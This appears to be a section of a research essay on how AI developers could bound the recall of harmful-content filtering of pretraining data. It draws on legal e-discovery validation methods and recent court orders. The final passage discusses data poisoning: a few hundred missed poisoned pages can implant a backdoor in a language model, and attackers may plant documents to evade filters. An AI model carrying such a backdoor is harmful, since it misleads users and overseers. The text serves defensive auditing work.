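By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. The developers therefore gave no usable bound on recall. According to Koltermann's summary, Cretu makes a similar complaint about image models, that many companies publicly support recommendations on child safety without revealing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

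Outsiders can't search a private corpus. Thiel's team could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published the links, and he suspects that other image models have the same problem to varying degrees. But a developer could publish a recall bound without releasing any training text. Readers would need to know the predicate, how many documents were removed and kept, how the developer drew the random sample, how large the sample was, how many target items it contained, and the measured error rates of whoever labelled it.

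## The standard of proof in legal document discovery

Outsiders who want to know how well a developer filtered its data are in a similar position to a party in a lawsuit. In the United States, each side can require the other to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents, a process called *discovery*. The searching side may prefer not to find the most damaging documents, and the other side can't see what the search left out. Courts have spent decades working out how much evidence of completeness to demand, and they usually demand much less than a recall guarantee.

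### A reasonable search

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limit discovery to material that is relevant, "proportional to the needs of the case" and not privileged (privilege mainly protects confidential communications with lawyers). Judges assess proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A lawyer must also sign the response to certify that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that this has never required lawyers to read every document.

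The rules do not set a required recall either. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, list rulings in which judges told parties to validate their searches but named no passing score. In a case against Uber, for example, the court ordered disclosure of recall and prevalence and declined to specify a percentage for either. The article concludes that perfection is not the standard. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but lawyers elsewhere describe the same practice. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, says that courts have generally treated a recall of 70% to 80% as defensible. (ESI is electronically stored information.)

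Cost is the main reason. In one case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. A party could reasonably refuse to spend that much in a dispute over $500,000, even if it knew that the spending would turn up a few more relevant documents.

### From keywords to machine review

In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested whether legal teams could tell how complete their own searches were. Lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 topics related to a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. They kept revising their searches and reading the results until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%.

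Precision was 79%, so most of the documents the searchers retrieved were relevant. Grossman and Cormack point out that people often mistake high precision for high recall. They also cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%. A lawyer's sincere belief that a search was thorough is therefore very weak evidence that it was.

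Later tests confirmed that keyword searches miss many relevant documents. In TREC's evaluations of legal searches from 2006 to 2008, keyword searches had an average recall of 57%, 22% and 24%. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack reported that two methods of technology-assisted review were at least as effective as having people read everything, with a tiny fraction of the effort. Most of the other machine methods in the same evaluations did worse.

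The following year, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck issued the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes his statement that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". Courts in Ireland, England and Australia later approved the method too. According to Twigger, judges in the early American cases considered whether the process was reasonable and cooperative, and did not require a particular score.

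### How lawyers validate a search

Some teams use a *control set*, a random sample of the collection that they label and keep out of the model's training data. They estimate the model's recall as the share of relevant documents in the control set that it finds. If 1% of the collection is relevant, a control set of 2,400 documents contains about 24 relevant ones. A model that finds 18 of them has an estimated recall of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 90%. Adjusting the model until it does well on the control set also introduces sequential bias.

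Other teams wait until the review is over, draw an elusion sample from the documents that nobody read, and calculate recall from that sample and the number of documents the reviewers accepted. This method assumes that the reviewers labelled everything they read correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example of what happens when they didn't:

| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never read |
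|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, estimated recall is 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

This example is extreme, since 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were relevant, but ACEDS also cites real reviews with large gaps between recall estimates. In a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and others, the elusion method gave recalls of 94%, 89% and 91% where sampling every part gave 65%, 69% and 55%. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported a review with a recall of 100% by the elusion method and 64% by a blind sample of the whole collection. The elusion sample found no relevant documents among those the software had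 discarded. The missed documents were ones that human reviewers had read and wrongly rejected.

Judges in two large cases, one over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and the other over insulin prices, have refused to accept an elusion sample alone. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he has an interest in stricter validation, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

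Grossman and Cormack's protocol samples every part of the collection. They adapted it from a 2018 order in an antitrust case about chicken, in which Grossman was the court's special master, an expert who helps a judge manage a case. It works as follows:

1. Divide the collection into documents that the search accepted, documents that people read and rejected, documents that the software excluded, and documents that a keyword search excluded beforehand.
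2. Draw 400 documents at random from each of the two groups that people or software accepted or people rejected, and 1,600 from each of the two groups that nobody read.
3. Shuffle them together. A lawyer who knows the case labels them all without seeing which group a document came from, its earlier label or its score.
4. Scale up the number of relevant documents in each sample to its whole group. Estimated recall is the number in the accepted group divided by the total.
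5. Give the other side the recall estimate, a table showing the group and new label of every sampled document, and copies of any relevant documents from the sample that it should have received.
6. Discuss with the other side whether the review is complete. If too much is missing, resume the review and validate again. If the two sides disagree, the court decides.

The shuffling matters because a reviewer who knows that every document came from the reject pile is likely to judge differently, even with the best intentions.

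Grossman and Cormack consider an estimated recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, since two competent teams agree on only about 70% of relevant documents. An estimate in that range supports this conclusion only when an independent expert supplies the labels. If a team treats its own labels as the truth and then discards 30% of the documents it labeled relevant, its recall is 70% by its own labels but 49% or less by an independent expert's.

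Reaching 70% recall doesn't make a review adequate either. Grossman and Cormack suggest that 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical case are similar to one another and perhaps only marginally important. A review that always misses a small, unusual and important group is deficient whatever its recall. They recommend looking for such groups with extra keyword searches among the excluded documents. These searches aren't random samples, so they can't support a statistical bound, but they can work well when relevant documents are rare and someone can guess what the missing ones look like.

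### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In 2026, a federal court in California had to decide how much of this evidence a party must share when a language model reviews the documents. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* are subscribers who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market. LinkedIn planned to filter the files of 19 people with 25 search strings and then review 204,444 documents with Relativity aiR, a tool built on a large language model. The tool would use no training set and would make the final decision on each document's relevance, and people would check samples from each category.

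The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings, make LinkedIn run the tool on all the files, and order disclosure of elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order signed on June 30.

Beeler found that the plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general without showing that any search string was too narrow. Skipping the filter would also have been expensive, since two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the strings and allowed the plaintiffs to return with specific objections.

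She gave two reasons for refusing to order the validation figures:

- The parties' existing agreement required each side to disclose only whether it would use technology-assisted review. Beeler treated aiR as a form of it, so LinkedIn had already complied.
- Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for evidence about the search itself. A party has to point to a specific deficiency first, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

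Peck, the judge in *Da Silva Moore*, now works at the law firm DLA Piper. He and a colleague call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI as the final decision-maker. But the plaintiffs did not object to the use of the tool itself (DLA Piper, 2026). The order doesn't bind other courts, and it contains no finding about the tool's accuracy.

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the decision, arguing that a language model is just another way to classify documents within the same process. For validation this is right, because a random sample measures recall in the same way whatever model did the sorting. That is also a good reason to want the sample's results, which the order does not give the plaintiffs. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the party holding the documents can measure elusion. The other side must show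 a gap in what it received before it can see the numbers that might reveal one, so it has to find the gap some other way, for example by noticing that part of an email exchange is missing.

Elusion estimates for the tool would probably have covered only the documents left after the search strings were applied. Beeler cited several precedents for filtering first, including the 2013 decision *In re Biomet*. According to Grossman and Cormack, the court in that case concluded that the process had missed a comparatively modest number of documents, although the keywords alone had missed about 40% of the relevant ones. Even good keywords reduce overall recall. If keywords, software and reviewers each have a recall of 85%, overall recall is 61%, compared with 72% without the keywords.

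### What a 3% elusion limit allows

Within a week of the LinkedIn order, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the same federal district approved much more demanding terms in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. The plaintiffs are authors who allege that Cerebras, best known for its AI chips, trained language models on pirated books. If either side uses AI to decide which documents to hand over, it must disclose the model, its prompts and any later changes to them. It must also sample the documents the AI excluded, with a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points, and report recall, precision and prevalence as well as the elusion rate.

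The order provides that the elusion rate "shall not exceed 3%", according to Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the 3% as an expectation. Twigger explains that a higher rate obliges the parties to confer and take corrective measures.

Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts Beeler, who treated generative AI as ordinary technology-assisted review, with Illman, who gave it separate rules. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the Cerebras parties negotiated those rules themselves and Illman approved them, while Beeler was deciding a dispute under a 2023 agreement that didn't mention generative AI.

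Whether an elusion rate of 3% is aggressive, as Twigger considers it, depends on how many relevant documents the search found. Suppose a search finds 20,000 relevant documents and leaves out 900,000 documents. At 3% elusion, it has missed 27,000 relevant documents, and recall is 20,000 ÷ 47,000, or 43%. The table shows how recall changes with the number found, again with 900,000 documents left out.

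| Relevant documents found | Recall at 3% elusion | Elusion rate that gives 80% recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 7% | 0.06% |
| 20,000 | 43% | 0.56% |
| 200,000 | 88% | 5.6% |

The limit is strict only in the last row, where relevant documents are common. If less than 3% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing meets the limit. The duty to report recall is therefore a better protection, since the other side would at least see the 43% and could object.

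The 95% confidence level determines the size of the sample, about 2,400 documents. It doesn't mean that the parties can be 95% sure the elusion rate is below 3%. If 72 of the sampled documents are relevant, the sample's elusion rate is exactly 3% and the search passes. The 95% interval then runs from about 2.4% to 3.8%, which corresponds to 21,000 to 34,000 missed documents and a recall of 37% to 49%. If the parties only compare the sample's rate with 3%, a search with a true elusion rate of 3.5% passes about one time in ten.

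### What a safety audit can borrow

Safety auditors can use much of the lawyers' procedure, including sampling plans fixed in advance and blind review. They can also publish a table of every sampled document's group and label so that outsiders can recompute the recall estimate. If the documents' text is dangerous, auditors can leave it out of the table and have a trusted outside reviewer check the labels.

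The two California cases also suggest that the terms of disclosure should be settled before the review begins. The Cerebras parties agreed on validation figures beforehand, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for them later and got none. A regulator or customer who wants a recall bound from an AI developer should require it in advance, because only the developer has the data afterwards.

The sample sizes used in legal discovery are too small for the running example. If a sample of 1,600 documents from an unread group contains no relevant ones, Grossman and Cormack conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.23% of the group is relevant. In the running example, 0.23% of the excluded pool is 2.3 million documents, while the search missed only 50. A 3% elusion limit would allow 30 million missed documents.

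Proportionality is also a poor guide for an audit. In a lawsuit, the money at stake helps determine how much searching is reasonable. A backdoor can harm people who have no connection to the developer, and that harm has no such obvious limit.

Discovery also rarely involves documents that someone planted to defeat the search. Employees mostly write their emails for other reasons, often before anyone expects a lawsuit. Anyone with a motive to hide documents is more likely to be on the side that runs the search, and courts can punish that side for a false certification. A similar legal duty would give some protection against a developer that audits its own corpus carelessly, but none against an anonymous attacker.

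Finally, lawyers can often tolerate individual misses, because a fact in one email may also appear in another or come out when a witness testifies. But poisoned documents that an auditor misses can still do harm, even if the auditor has found others like them. A recall of 75%, respectable in court, would leave 250 of 1,000 poisoned pages, enough to create the backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Even one missed page may be too many if it contains working instructions for a weapon.
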